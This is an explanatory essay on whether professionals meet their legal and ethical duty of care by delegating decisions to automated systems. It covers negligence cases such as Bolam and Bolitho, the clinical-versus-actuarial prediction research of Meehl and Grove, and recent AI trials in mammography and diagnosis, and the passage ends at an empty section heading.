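# The duty of care in professional decisions and whether delegating judgment to an automated system can satisfy it

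## What a professional's duty of care requires

A duty of care is the obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harming people who foreseeably depend on one's conduct. Doctors, lawyers, accountants, trustees and company directors owe some version of it to the people they serve. A client harmed by a professional's failure to take this care can usually sue for damages, and the professional's regulator may also intervene. For most of its history the duty governed judgments that professionals made themselves or delegated to other people, but they can now delegate some of them to software that makes fewer mistakes than they do.

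In a hypothetical breast-screening clinic, a radiologist (a doctor who interprets medical images) used to read every scan. The clinic then bought a system that had made fewer errors than its radiologists in a trial on the clinic's own past scans, and the system now does the first reading. If it marks a scan as clear, the patient gets a letter telling her that all is well. If it flags a scan, a radiologist looks at the image and the system's markings and decides whether to call the patient back. Months later, a woman learns that she has a cancer that was visible on a scan the system had marked as clear and no doctor had looked at. Did the clinic take the care it owed her?

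The scan reader is an automated procedure, meaning any fixed rule, statistical formula or AI system that turns information about a case into a prediction or decision. Even a points score on a paper checklist counts. The clinic uses the system as decision support for flagged scans, since a professional considers the output before deciding. When the system marks a scan as clear, the clinic acts on that output without a fresh judgment by a professional, so it has delegated the judgment. The scan of the woman with cancer was one of those delegated to the system.

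A system is statistically superior to a group of professionals if it produces better results on average, over a stated set of cases and by a stated measure. It might miss fewer cancers but wrongly flag more healthy women, or do better on one hospital's scans and worse on another's. It can also do better overall but worse for some patients. If radiologists would have missed twelve cancers in a year and the system missed eight, the radiologists might still have caught some of those eight. Some systems have reached statistical superiority on particular tasks. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, cites a Google Health system that in 2020 read mammograms with fewer missed cancers and fewer false alarms than human experts, and a 2025 study in which neural networks beat expert examiners at detecting ovarian cancer on ultrasound.

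### The elements of negligence

Courts would decide the woman's claim under the law of negligence. She would have to prove that the clinic owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty by falling below the standard of care, that the breach caused her damage, and that the law compensates that kind of damage.

The general duty of care dates from the House of Lords' decision in *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932). In August 1928, a friend bought Mrs Donoghue a ginger beer in a café in Paisley. The bottle was opaque, and she had already drunk some of the ginger beer when her friend poured out the rest and a decomposed snail floated out. She claimed £500 from the manufacturer for shock and illness, although she had no contract with him. His counsel argued that a manufacturer owed such a consumer no duty unless the article was dangerous in itself or he knew it to be dangerous. The Lords assumed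 for the sake of argument that her story was true and held, by three to two, that the manufacturer did owe her a duty.

Lord Atkin's speech in the case set out the general principle that people must take reasonable care to avoid acts or omissions that they can reasonably foresee would injure their neighbour. A neighbour in law is anyone "so closely and directly affected by my act" that one ought to have that person in mind. The clinic clearly owed the woman a duty, since she was its patient. A duty also has a scope, meaning the risks it guards against. In *Khan v Meadows* (2021), the UK Supreme Court listed six questions for a negligence claim and put scope before breach. A doctor's carelessness had left a woman unaware that she carried the gene for haemophilia. Her son had both haemophilia and autism, and the court held that the doctor was not liable for the costs of the autism. By the same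 reasoning, the clinic's duty covers the cancers that a mammogram is meant to find, but not every illness the patient later develops.

Most of the difficulty lies in deciding whether a professional has breached the duty. As Berz puts it, liability attaches to the failure to make a reasonable choice, and a choice can be wrong without being unreasonable. In *Roe v Ministry of Health* (1954), for example, the Court of Appeal found no negligence after two men were left paralysed after minor operations. Phenol had seeped into their anaesthetic through invisible cracks in the glass ampoules, and the anaesthetists had not foreseen at the time that this could happen. Lord Justice Denning wrote that "we must not condemn as negligence that which is only a misadventure". He reasoned that if doctors had to pay for everything that went wrong, they would think more of their own safety than of their patients.

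A court would judge the clinic's decisions to install the system and to leave the clear scans unread by what the clinic knew or should have known at the time, so neither the missed cancer nor the system's good record would settle whether the clinic breached its duty. The woman would also have to prove causation on the balance of probabilities. If a competent radiologist would probably have missed the tumour too, her claim fails even if the clinic was careless.

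### How courts set the professional standard

Courts judge ordinary activities by what a reasonable person would do. This standard is objective, so a court makes no general allowance for a defendant's inexperience, though it does expect more of someone with special knowledge. Judges and jurors cannot easily say what a reasonable psychiatrist would do, so in England they look to the profession for the answer.

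They do so under a test that Mr Justice McNair gave to a jury in *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam, a salesman with depression, had agreed to electro-convulsive therapy, which uses an electric current through the brain to cause a fit. His doctor gave him no muscle relaxant and did not restrain his limbs, though a nurse stood on each side in case he fell. The convulsion dislocated both his hips and drove the heads of his thigh bones through the sockets of his pelvis. Everyone at the trial agreed that a relaxant would have almost eliminated the risk of fracture. The hospital's doctors replied that fractures were rare and relaxants carried a small risk of death, so they gave them only to certain patients, such as those with arthritis. Their consultant knew of eight deaths after the therapy, at least five in patients who had received relaxants and one in a patient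 who had not. Bolam's own expert, Dr Randall, gave relaxants to all his patients, but conceded that he could not call another doctor incompetent merely for not using them.

McNair told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice "accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men" skilled in the field, even if another body of opinion disagrees. But he said a doctor may not go on "pig-headedly" with an old technique that practically all informed opinion has rejected, like a surgeon who does not believe in antiseptics. He also told the jury to judge the treatment by the knowledge of 1954, when it took place. The jury found for the hospital.

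McNair also told the jury that it did not have to decide which of the two practices was better, and this is the point that matters most for automated procedures. The hospital's figures would not have settled that question, because McNair's summary gives no totals for patients treated with and without relaxants, and death rates cannot be calculated without them. Under his test, a defendant can win the case even if the other method is shown to be safer. isurv, a reference service for surveyors, describes the test as widely accepted for professional negligence in all fields.

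One worry about the *Bolam* test is that a profession could excuse almost any practice by finding a few respectable members who follow it. The House of Lords addressed this in *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Patrick Bolitho, aged two, went home from St Bartholomew's Hospital in London after treatment for croup in January 1984 and returned the next day, again struggling to breathe. According to PolyU's summary of the case, he seemed much better the following morning but by the afternoon was wheezing badly and had turned white. The nurses contacted Dr Janet Horn, the senior paediatric registrar, who did not come. Patrick recovered from this attack and from a second, but then his breathing failed, his heart stopped, and he suffered catastrophic brain damage.

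The health authority admitted that Dr Horn had breached her duty by neither attending nor sending a deputy, but denied that this had made any difference. Only intubation (passing a tube into the windpipe to keep it open) would have saved the boy, and Dr Horn said she would not have intubated him if she had come. The courts therefore had to decide whether a competent doctor at the bedside could properly have decided against it, and the experts disagreed. Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a judge need not accept a body of expert opinion just because distinguished people hold it. The opinion must have a logical basis, and if it turns on risks and benefits, the experts must actually have weighed them. He accepted that the defence experts had done so, since the boy had seemed well between attacks and intubating a small child has its own dangers, and the claim failed.

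*Bolitho* set out a strong principle that did not change the outcome of that case, and later judges have kept it narrow. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court restated the law as the *Bolam* test with the qualification that a court may "in a rare case" reject professional opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis. (Advice to patients about the risks of treatment has followed a different rule since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* in 2015.) The clinic therefore needs a responsible body of radiologists who would accept leaving the clear scans unread and whose reasons would withstand a judge's scrutiny. The trial on past scans would be a large part of those reasons, but the clinic would still need the radiologists' support.

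American courts have traditionally deferred to the profession even more. Choi (2024) explains in *AI Malpractice* that a malpractice jury may decide only whether the professional departed from customary practice, not whether the custom was reasonable. Rebecca Crootof, reviewing the article in Jotwell, contrasts this professional standard, which the profession sets, with the ordinary one, under which a jury decides what was reasonable. Crootof adds that the professional standard does not cover everything a professional does. For example, a pharmacist who accidentally misfills a prescription is held to the ordinary standard.

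Choi argues that deference to custom makes sense when the science is uncertain enough that practitioners have to use judgment, bad outcomes happen even when practitioners are competent, and society needs the service anyway. Without deference, jurors who see a dead patient or a lost lawsuit would find fault too easily. On this account, courts have less reason to defer as a field becomes more exact, and Choi notes that they have already stopped deferring to architects and engineers. Error rates measured over thousands of scans could lead courts to stop deferring to radiologists too, at least on the reading of images.

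Some American courts never fully accepted custom as the standard of care. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a woman of 32 had gone blind from glaucoma. Ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease, but the Supreme Court of Washington State still found the defendant negligent. Critics attacked the decision and few courts followed it, but the law has since moved some way towards it. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers that publishes summaries of the law often cited by courts, approved a new statement on medical malpractice. Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025) quotes its test: the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances. The blog also quotes the law professor Philip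 Peters on how this differs from custom: a court asks "what a reasonable physician would have done, not what is usually done".

Under the new statement, a doctor can cite an authoritative practice guideline as evidence of reasonable care, but a patient cannot use a departure from the guideline to establish a breach. Its effect on court decisions is uncertain. The blog had found no reported opinion on the new text by March 2025, and *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), an article in the medical journal JAMA, predicts that many courts will keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now.

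Berz distinguishes two senses of "standard of care" in a footnote. It can mean the benchmark, which is the reasonably competent professional, or the conduct that the benchmark requires at a given time, such as "read every scan by eye" or "use the software". The benchmark stays fixed while the conduct changes with knowledge and equipment. McNair's surgeon without antiseptics would have met the benchmark in the eighteenth century but not in 1957, judged each time against a competent surgeon of the day. So someone who says that AI is changing the standard of care may be right about the conduct but wrong about the benchmark. Anyone who says that a system "meets the standard of care" because it makes fewer errors than doctors has replaced the benchmark with a comparison of results.

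### What professional ethics adds

A professional who satisfies a court may still have to answer to a regulator, and codes of ethics require more than negligence law does. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most US states have adopted in some form, define competent representation as "the legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary" for the work. They separately require "reasonable diligence and promptness". The American Medical Association's Principles of Medical Ethics call for competent care "with compassion and respect for human dignity and rights", and require a physician caring for a patient to "regard responsibility to the patient as paramount".

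Diligence and thoroughness describe how someone works, so a good result does not show that a lawyer was thorough. It is even harder to infer compassion or respect from an error rate, because these are attitudes toward a person. But none of these requirements means that the professional must carry out every step in person, and lawyers have long used clerks, as doctors have used laboratories.

Loyalty also has a legal form, the fiduciary duty, which is a stricter duty to act loyally and prudently for another person. Trustees owe it to beneficiaries, directors to their companies and lawyers to their clients. The prudence part is close to ordinary negligence, but the loyalty part is different, as two English cases show. In *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew* (1996), a solicitor carelessly gave a lender wrong information. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a breach of fiduciary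 duty, because doing a job incompetently is not in itself disloyal. In *Regal (Hastings) Ltd v Gulliver* (1942), directors had profited from shares they could buy only because they were directors. They had to hand over the profit even though they had acted honestly and the company had lost nothing, so a person can breach the duty of loyalty without being careless or causing a loss. Choi observes that malpractice law has come to include loyalty as well as care, but warns against merging professional and fiduciary duties.

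The difference matters when the professional picks an automated procedure. A trustee who lets a program choose the trust's investments and takes a commission from the vendor without telling the beneficiaries would be in breach even if the program outperformed every adviser in the city.

### Three readings of "care"

People who argue about delegation often mean different things by "care", and the clinic's case comes out differently depending on which they mean.

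One meaning of care is securing the best expected result, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. This reading is appealing because the duty is meant to prevent harm. If the system's errors do less harm overall than the radiologists' errors, the clinic acted with care when it delegated, and insisting on a human reader would have been careless. *Helling* comes closest to this view, because the court looked past customary practice to an inexpensive test that would have saved a patient's sight. But the view is hard to reconcile with *Bolam*, where the jury did not have to decide which treatment was safer.

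In law, the duty of care usually means acting as a reasonable professional would. An automated system's accuracy is evidence, often strong evidence, that a clinic met this standard, but a court would also want to know how the clinic tested the system, on which patients, and what it did to catch failures. Berz argues on this basis that courts cannot reduce reasonableness to statistical superiority, because a clinician's obligations depend on what a human decision-maker can understand and act on. Delegation meets the standard if competent radiologists with the same information would have delegated in the same way. This test is harder to apply when a system is new, because there may be no settled practice to consult and the first adopters have to act before a responsible body of opinion exists.

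Finally, care can mean giving the client one's own attention. Patients who complain that nobody looked at their scan mean this, and better software would not resolve their complaint. If the clinic owed this kind of care, it broke its duty to every woman whose scan nobody read, including the thousands who were healthy. *Bolitho* gives this view some support, because Dr Horn's failure to come was a breach even though the courts found that her presence would have changed nothing. But she breached her duty by neither attending nor sending a deputy, so the boy was owed the attention of a competent doctor, not necessarily hers. The courts had no reason in 1997 to consider whether the deputy could be a machine.

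## How automated procedures and professionals compare in accuracy

If an automated system can replace a doctor, it will be largely because the system is accurate. Researchers have compared automated procedures with professionals since the 1920s, and for much of that time the procedures were simple arithmetic that a clerk could do by hand.

### The record from 1928 to 1996

The earliest known comparison is a study of parole by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, which the Illinois parole board published in 1928. Burgess examined what happened to about 3,000 prisoners after their release. He took 21 facts about each man, such as his age, his type of offence and whether he had held a job, and counted how many were favourable. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts offended again, while 19 of the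 25 men with fewer than five did.

Prison psychiatrists had also sorted the men into likely violators, unlikely violators and uncertain cases. In Recht's account, which covers 1,000 of the men, two psychiatrists were right in 85% and 80% of their predictions of success, and in 30% and 51% of their predictions of failure. Burgess's count, which predicted success for men with at least ten favourable facts, was right in 86% of its predictions of success and 51% of its predictions of failure, and it gave a prediction for every man. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes three psychiatrists, who did slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. In both accounts, the psychiatrists had no clear advantage over simple counting, even though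 they could set aside the men they were unsure about.

Later studies gave the professionals more information. In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from two numbers, the student's aptitude test score and high-school record. The counsellors had both numbers, further test results, an interviewer's notes and an eight-page form on matters such as hobbies and the books in the student's home. They also interviewed each student themselves. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

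In 1941, Wittman tested a 30-item scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90% of the patients who went into remission and 85% of those who did not improve, compared with 52% and 49% for the hospital's psychiatrists. Grove and Meehl's figures imply an overall accuracy of about 81% for the scale and 45% for the psychiatrists across all 343 patients. The therapy staff also judged the outcomes, and Grove and Meehl suspect that this made the psychiatrists' predictions look more accurate than they were.

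Most items on Wittman's scale were clinicians' own impressions of the patient, some as loose as whether he had an "anal" or an "oral" character in Freud's sense. The scale therefore replaced only the step at which the psychiatrists combined their observations into a forecast. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the book that made the subject famous, the psychologist Paul Meehl insisted on separating how facts are gathered from how they are combined. He asked whether, given the same facts about a person, people predict better by weighing them in their heads or by applying a fixed rule. In all but one of the about 20 relevant studies he found, the rule did at least as well as the professionals, and a later critic showed that the exception was a tie.

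The book alarmed clinicians and prompted many more comparisons. William Grove later pooled them in a meta-analysis (a statistical study of other studies), which Grove and Meehl summarise. He looked for research in English since the 1920s that compared at least one human prediction with at least one mechanical one, on any question about health or human behaviour. He found 136 studies containing 617 comparisons, which covered diagnosis, treatment outcomes, success in training, parole violations and bankruptcies of firms. The human judges ranged from novices to medical specialists, and the rules ranged from a single cut-off score to early AI programs.

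Grove's result is convincing largely because of his rules for including studies. Both methods had to make predictions about the same people, so that neither had easier cases. For the same reason, he left out comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict but the formula had to predict for everyone, unless he could treat "maybe" as a middle score. He also required that the formula use no information that the clinician lacked. In most of the studies, the clinicians had everything the formula used and other material besides, as Sarbin's counsellors did. Unequal information could therefore explain a result that favoured the clinicians, but not one that favoured the formula.

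Grove took the median difference within each study as its result, and counted one method as more accurate only if the difference was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. By this measure, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 showed about equal accuracy and 8 favoured the clinician. The eight had no subject or type of clinician in common, and Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and to the clinicians having more information than the formula. Clinicians' training and experience made little difference to how they compared with the formula. A later meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) had similar results. According to Recht's summary, 52% of 48 predictions favoured statistical methods, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured clinical judgment.

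Grove and Meehl argue for counting ties in the formula's favour, because a formula usually costs less than a professional's time. That is reasonable for an administrator managing a budget, but in a tie the formula gives the client no better prediction than the professional would. The overall tally also doesn't show how likely a particular tool is to beat a professional, because it combines good formulas with crude ones and specialists with beginners. It does shift the burden of proof to professionals who expect to beat a well-tested formula through experience alone, since most of the evidence is against them.

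### Why scoring by averages favours the formula

Recht thinks the formula was almost certain to outperform professionals once everyone had agreed on how to score their predictions. The argument adapts a standard piece of decision theory from the statistician Abraham Wald, and a parole board is a convenient example.

The board must predict whether each of N prisoners will offend again. The outcome is 1 if he does and 0 if he does not, and the prediction p is a number between 0 and 1. Before the contest starts, the organisers choose a scoring rule S, which assigns a penalty to each pair of prediction and outcome. The forecaster with the lowest average penalty over the N prisoners wins.

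Now sort the prisoners into groups whose recorded data are identical. A forecaster who has only the record must give everyone in a group the same prediction, because nothing in the record tells them apart. Suppose that a group has n members and that a share q of them go on to offend. The group's average penalty is then

q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)

and the overall average is the sum of these group averages, each multiplied by the group's share of the prisoners, n/N. The prediction for one group has no effect on the penalty in another, so the forecaster can minimise the total by minimising each group's penalty separately. Within a group, the expression contains only one fact about the men, which is q. Whatever scoring rule the organisers chose, the best prediction depends on the group's rate of reoffending and on nothing else about its members.

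The Brier score, a common rule for judging forecasts, is the square of the gap between prediction and outcome, so lower scores are better. If a forecaster assigns probability p to everyone in a group, and a share q of them offend again, the average score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. If 30 out of 100 men with the same record offend again, the best prediction for each of them is 0.3, with an average score of 0.21. A psychiatrist who said 0.5 for all of them would score 0.25. If forecasts were judged only by counting right and wrong answers, the best forecaster would predict that none of the 100 will offend again, and would be right about 70 of them.

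Nobody knows q in advance, but a forecaster can estimate it from the rate among similar people in the past, as an actuarial table does. Recht calls the result "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of metric determines which method is best. On this view, researchers who score predictions by their average success have already chosen a statistical standard, so they should expect statistical methods to do well by it.

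The argument holds only if the possible outcomes are few enough to count, someone has put the facts into machine-readable form, and future cases resemble past ones. Meehl accepted such limits and thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions.

Even under these conditions, the derivation shows only that no forecaster working from the record can beat the true group rates, and a real formula has to estimate those rates. Burgess had about 3,000 men, but his 21 facts, each marked favourable or not, allow more than two million different records. If he had grouped men by identical records, almost every group would have been empty or nearly so. He could estimate rates only because he reduced each record to a total between 0 and 21, which treated men with quite different histories as alike. Recht stresses that a formula can fail by using too few facts, too many or the wrong ones.

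The derivation also assumes that the professional and the procedure work from the same record, which was not the case in most of Grove's studies. A psychiatrist who could tell from an interview which 30 of the 100 men would offend would easily beat the table, and the algebra allows for this. Meehl accepted that a clinician might notice a decisive fact missing from the table, such as a broken leg, though he wanted someone to count how often such insights proved right. The scoring rule therefore explains only why a professional with the same facts is unlikely to beat the table. Grove's studies showed empirically that professionals with more facts also rarely did.

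### Recent comparisons in medicine

Language models, AI systems that read and write ordinary text, have loosened the first two of Recht's conditions. They can work from a doctor's notes and can name any disease, whereas Burgess's method could only sort men into two classes. Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO, also decides what to ask the patient and which tests to order.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version, in which a single language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, one picks the tests that would best distinguish between them, and one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. Another objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the last checks the panel's work for errors. The panel then asks a question, orders tests or commits to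 a diagnosis.

The researchers tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case began with two or three sentences about the patient, and a second language model with access to the full case file gave further findings only in response to specific requests. If someone ordered a test that the patient's real doctors had not done, this model generated a plausible result, because "not available" would have hinted that the test was irrelevant. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and found none that gave the diagnosis away. A third model graded the final answers and counted an answer as correct if any error in it would not have changed the patient's treatment much. Physicians also graded 112 of the answers, and their grades differed from the model's on five.

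*Science* published results for the current system, MAI-DxO, on 22 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it found the right diagnosis in 83% of the journal cases, compared with 36% for physicians with textbooks and online references. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the system's investigations also cost less than the physicians'.

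These gaps are far wider than the ten points Grove required for a win, and the emergency cases show that the system's lead extends beyond unusual diagnoses. But the cases were simulations in which MAI-DxO received accurate answers to its questions, so they do not show how well it would diagnose a patient who is confused or has forgotten something, or whether its patients would recover sooner. Microsoft plans to study it next at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will compare its assessments of patients with those of physicians.

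A study in *Science* compared an OpenAI model with physicians, using records of actual emergency patients. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases and the physicians in 55%. Epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) notes that the model, o1, dates from 2024, and advises doctors to use such models as second opinions until researchers have tested them on new patients.

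Breast screening has a stronger kind of evidence, from a randomised trial in an ordinary public programme. The Swedish MASAI trial assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the AI sorted scans by risk, sent high-risk scans to two radiologists and the rest to one, and gave the radiologists decision support as they read.

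*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a paper by an expert panel, reports that screening with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do, and false alarms did not rise significantly. Detecting more cancers is not always a benefit, since some tumours would never have made the woman ill, but the panel notes that most of the additional ones were small invasive cancers, which doctors want to find early.

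Interval cancers, which are found between a clear screening result and the next appointment, are better evidence of what screening misses. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet*, reports the trial's results on these cancers. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women and 93 women. The researchers set out to show that AI support was not appreciably worse than two radiologists, and they did. In a trial of this size, the difference could be due to chance, and the European panel describes it as non-significant.

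The MASAI trial is good evidence for a clinic that wants to replace one of two radiologists with AI, but much weaker evidence for the hypothetical clinic that missed a patient's cancer. At least one radiologist read every scan in the trial, while no radiologist at that clinic read the scans the AI marked as clear.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a Norwegian study, gives some idea of what such a clinic would risk. It looks back at how a commercial system scored scans from women who turned out to have cancer, on a scale from 1 to 10. The version that MASAI used gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. If radiologists had read only the scans that scored 10, nobody would have looked at the scans for about one in eight of those cancers. That version also gave the top score to 45% of the interval cancers, on scans that the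 screening programme had passed as clear, so a closer look might have caught some of them. Whether patients would be better off overall depends on how many cancers the clinic would miss and how many more it would catch, and it would need to find that out before it stopped reading the low-scoring scans.

### What a comparison has to show

Before relying on a published comparison, a professional has to check that it measured what clients need. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a systematic review in which AI generally had higher sensitivity than radiologists but slightly lower specificity. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a reader catches, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader correctly clears. A clinic can nearly always raise one at the expense of the other by changing the score at which the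 system flags a scan. Judging which reader is more accurate therefore requires deciding how many unnecessary recalls are acceptable for each additional cancer caught.

The measure also has to match the task. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) reports that Rao and colleagues found language models did well at naming the final diagnosis but worse at differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms. The models' record therefore gives some reassurance to a doctor who wants a second opinion once the results are in, but less to one who wants to know at the first visit what to rule out. MAI-DxO's results are more relevant to that first visit, because the system had to build up each case from a few sentences.

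The comparison also depends on which professionals are tested and under what conditions. In the MAI-DxO study, access to reference materials raised physicians' score on the journal cases from 22% to 36%. These physicians were generalists working alone, but a patient with a baffling illness would probably see specialists, whom the study did not include. A family doctor can therefore use the study to judge whether the system is likely to do better than the doctor would alone, but it does not show whether the system would do better than a teaching hospital's specialists.

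Mammography has the same difficulty. *ESR Essentials* reports that AI clearly outperformed radiologists in reader studies, in which radiologists interpret a set of test scans. On average, AI had a 0.87 chance of rating a randomly chosen scan with cancer as more suspicious than one without, compared with 0.81 for the radiologists. But when researchers compared AI with the readings that radiologists had originally made in screening programmes, the two did about equally well. The second result is the relevant one for the clinic's patients, because their scans would otherwise have been read by a working screening service.

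Clinicians have long objected that a formula tested on other people's patients may not apply to their own. Grove and Meehl disagree. If a formula has beaten clinicians by 20% in several places, they argue, it might lose 10% in a new one and still do better than the clinicians there. The clinic can check whether its patients are unusual, and it has no reason to assume that its staff are better than the clinicians the formula beat elsewhere. Its staff also trained in other places, so their judgment may transfer just as poorly. A clinic that still has doubts can have a trainee or a clerk count how often the formula is right and wrong over a few hundred cases. Grove and Meehl consider clinical experience "only a prestigious synonym for anecdotal evidence", so they find it odd to call an imported formula unethical while relying on experience that nobody has checked.

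Their point about unchecked experience holds for any profession, but the rest of their reply applies better to the formulas of their time than to software that reads scans. They assume that the formula is much more accurate than the professional. In mammography, the software may be only about as accurate as a working screening service, so even a small loss of accuracy at a particular site could make it worse than the service. They also rely on evidence that simple weighted sums stay accurate in new settings because the exact weights hardly matter. That evidence does not extend to a neural network that works from the pixels of an image.

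A clinic would also learn little about a screening system's accuracy from a few hundred cases, because at five or six cancers per 1,000 women, 400 scans would contain about two. It can instead run the system on several years of its own past scans, for which it knows who developed cancer. The hypothetical clinic ran such a trial, and the trial's value depends on how many cancers it included and whether anyone followed up the women whose scans had seemed clear.

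An average can also hide differences between groups. Sarbin's equation was more accurate than the counsellors for male students but only equally accurate for female students. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that the gain in sensitivity in MASAI, from 73.8% to 80.5%, was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density. This is reassuring, because dense tissue makes tumours harder to see. But the whole trial had only about 175 interval cancers, so researchers comparing several groups could easily miss a real difference in one of them. A clinic whose patients differ from Swedish women in some other respect would have to check its own results. Statistics alone cannot settle what the clinic owes to a group for whom the system does worse, because that is partly a moral question.

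Finally, accuracy can change after the clinic has checked it. Recht warns that statistical rules can quickly lose accuracy because the people they describe change, and cites a 2022 study of AI models by Vela and colleagues. Technology companies call this problem staleness and constantly retrain their systems to prevent it. Recht thinks medicine is less careful and may leave a risk score unchanged for decades, although it stops working well within years. He supports the claim about medicine with a study of how long clinical guideline recommendations stay valid. That study is better evidence about written advice than about software, but a score derived from past patients can also become outdated.

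Updating an automated system also carries risk. In the Norwegian study, the newer version of the mammography system gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, up from 87.1%, while its figure for interval cancers barely changed. This was an improvement, but scores from the two versions were not quite equivalent, so a clinic that had used the old scores to decide which scans to leave unread would have to test that decision again before installing the new version.

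## The argument that using the more accurate procedure fulfils the duty

The clinic that missed the woman's cancer could defend itself by pointing to its system's results. It owed her reasonable care in looking for cancer, and it gave the first reading to whichever reader made fewer mistakes. Written out for any profession, the argument runs as follows:

1. A professional's duty is to serve the client's interests with reasonable care.
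2. A method's track record is the best evidence of how well it serves those interests.
3. The automated procedure has a better track record than the professional.
4. Therefore a professional who relies on the procedure acts with reasonable care, and one who prefers their own judgment needs a justification.

The clinic needs to show only that delegation can satisfy the duty. Some of the psychologists who developed the argument wanted the stronger conclusion that refusing to delegate breaches the duty. The stronger conclusion does not follow from the weaker one, since there can be more than one careful way to do a job.

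### Why Meehl and Dawes thought the weaker method unethical

Paul Meehl, who practised psychotherapy for about 50 years, attacked clinical judgment from inside the profession. Grove and Meehl quote a supermarket comparison from his 1986 article "Causes and Effects of My Disturbing Little Book", which looked back on his 1954 book. At the checkout, the clerk adds up the groceries instead of letting the shopper look over the heap and suggest that it comes to about $17, because everyone knows that people are bad at weighing and computing in their heads. The comparison is fair about arithmetic, but the till's total is correct by definition, whereas a formula for predicting suicide or reoffending gives only an estimate and may leave out something important.

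Grove and Meehl conclude that using the less efficient of two prediction procedures is "unethical" when people's freedom, health or careers depend on the result. In reply to clinicians who find statistics cold and degrading, they argue that a doctor who prescribes penicillin for a strep throat because studies show it works better can still be kind to the patient. They follow Thomas Aquinas in defining love as willing another person's good, which for someone making a prediction means choosing the method most likely to be right. They argue that a clinician who picks a worse method because it feels warmer is using the client to serve the clinician's own feelings, which violates Kant's rule against treating people merely as means.

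That charge is fair against a clinician who knows that the other method is better, but not against one who sincerely believes in their own judgment. Meehl (1997), in *Credentialed Persons, Credentialed Knowledge*, argued that sincerity is not enough, using himself as the example. He thought that he could recognise major depression, which carries a much higher risk of suicide than most other depressions, by an upper eyelid that covers part of the pupil and a lower lid that sags. Suppose he relies on this sign when deciding whether a patient can safely stay out of hospital, and a colleague's experience contradicts it. Without research, Meehl wrote, the two of them are like small boys arguing over whose father would win a fight. His certainty is "a fact about Meehl's biography", not evidence that the sign works. He concluded that insisting on having his way would be immoral as well as arrogant.

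Meehl objected to presenting untested beliefs as tested ones, not to acting on them, which nobody can avoid. He taught the eye sign to his students after warning them that some of what he taught would turn out to be wrong. His objection also applies to software. A hospital that installs a system because the vendor is confident in it knows no more about whether it works than Meehl knew about his eye sign.

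The psychologist Robyn Dawes, who wrote several papers with Meehl, made the ethical argument explicit in *The ethical implications of Paul Meehl's work on comparing clinical versus actuarial prediction methods* (2005). He gave two reasons for using a statistical rule when it predicts better than intuition. The first is that professionals should make the best predictions they can for their clients. The second is that clinicians should not offer to improve on a rule by intuition if research shows that they cannot.

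The argument from ability is easier to accept, because it does not assume that clients are always entitled to the best. But it also proves less, because clinicians and formulas were about equally accurate in nearly half of the studies that Grove collected, and a clinician who matches the formula is not attempting the impossible. That clinician still cannot honestly charge for a judgment on the ground that it is better than the formula's. Robert Holt, a psychologist who criticised Meehl's position for 40 years, came to roughly the same view. Grove and Meehl quote him as saying that clinicians who think they can predict anything better than a suitably programmed computer are foolish and "at times unethical".

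### Using both methods

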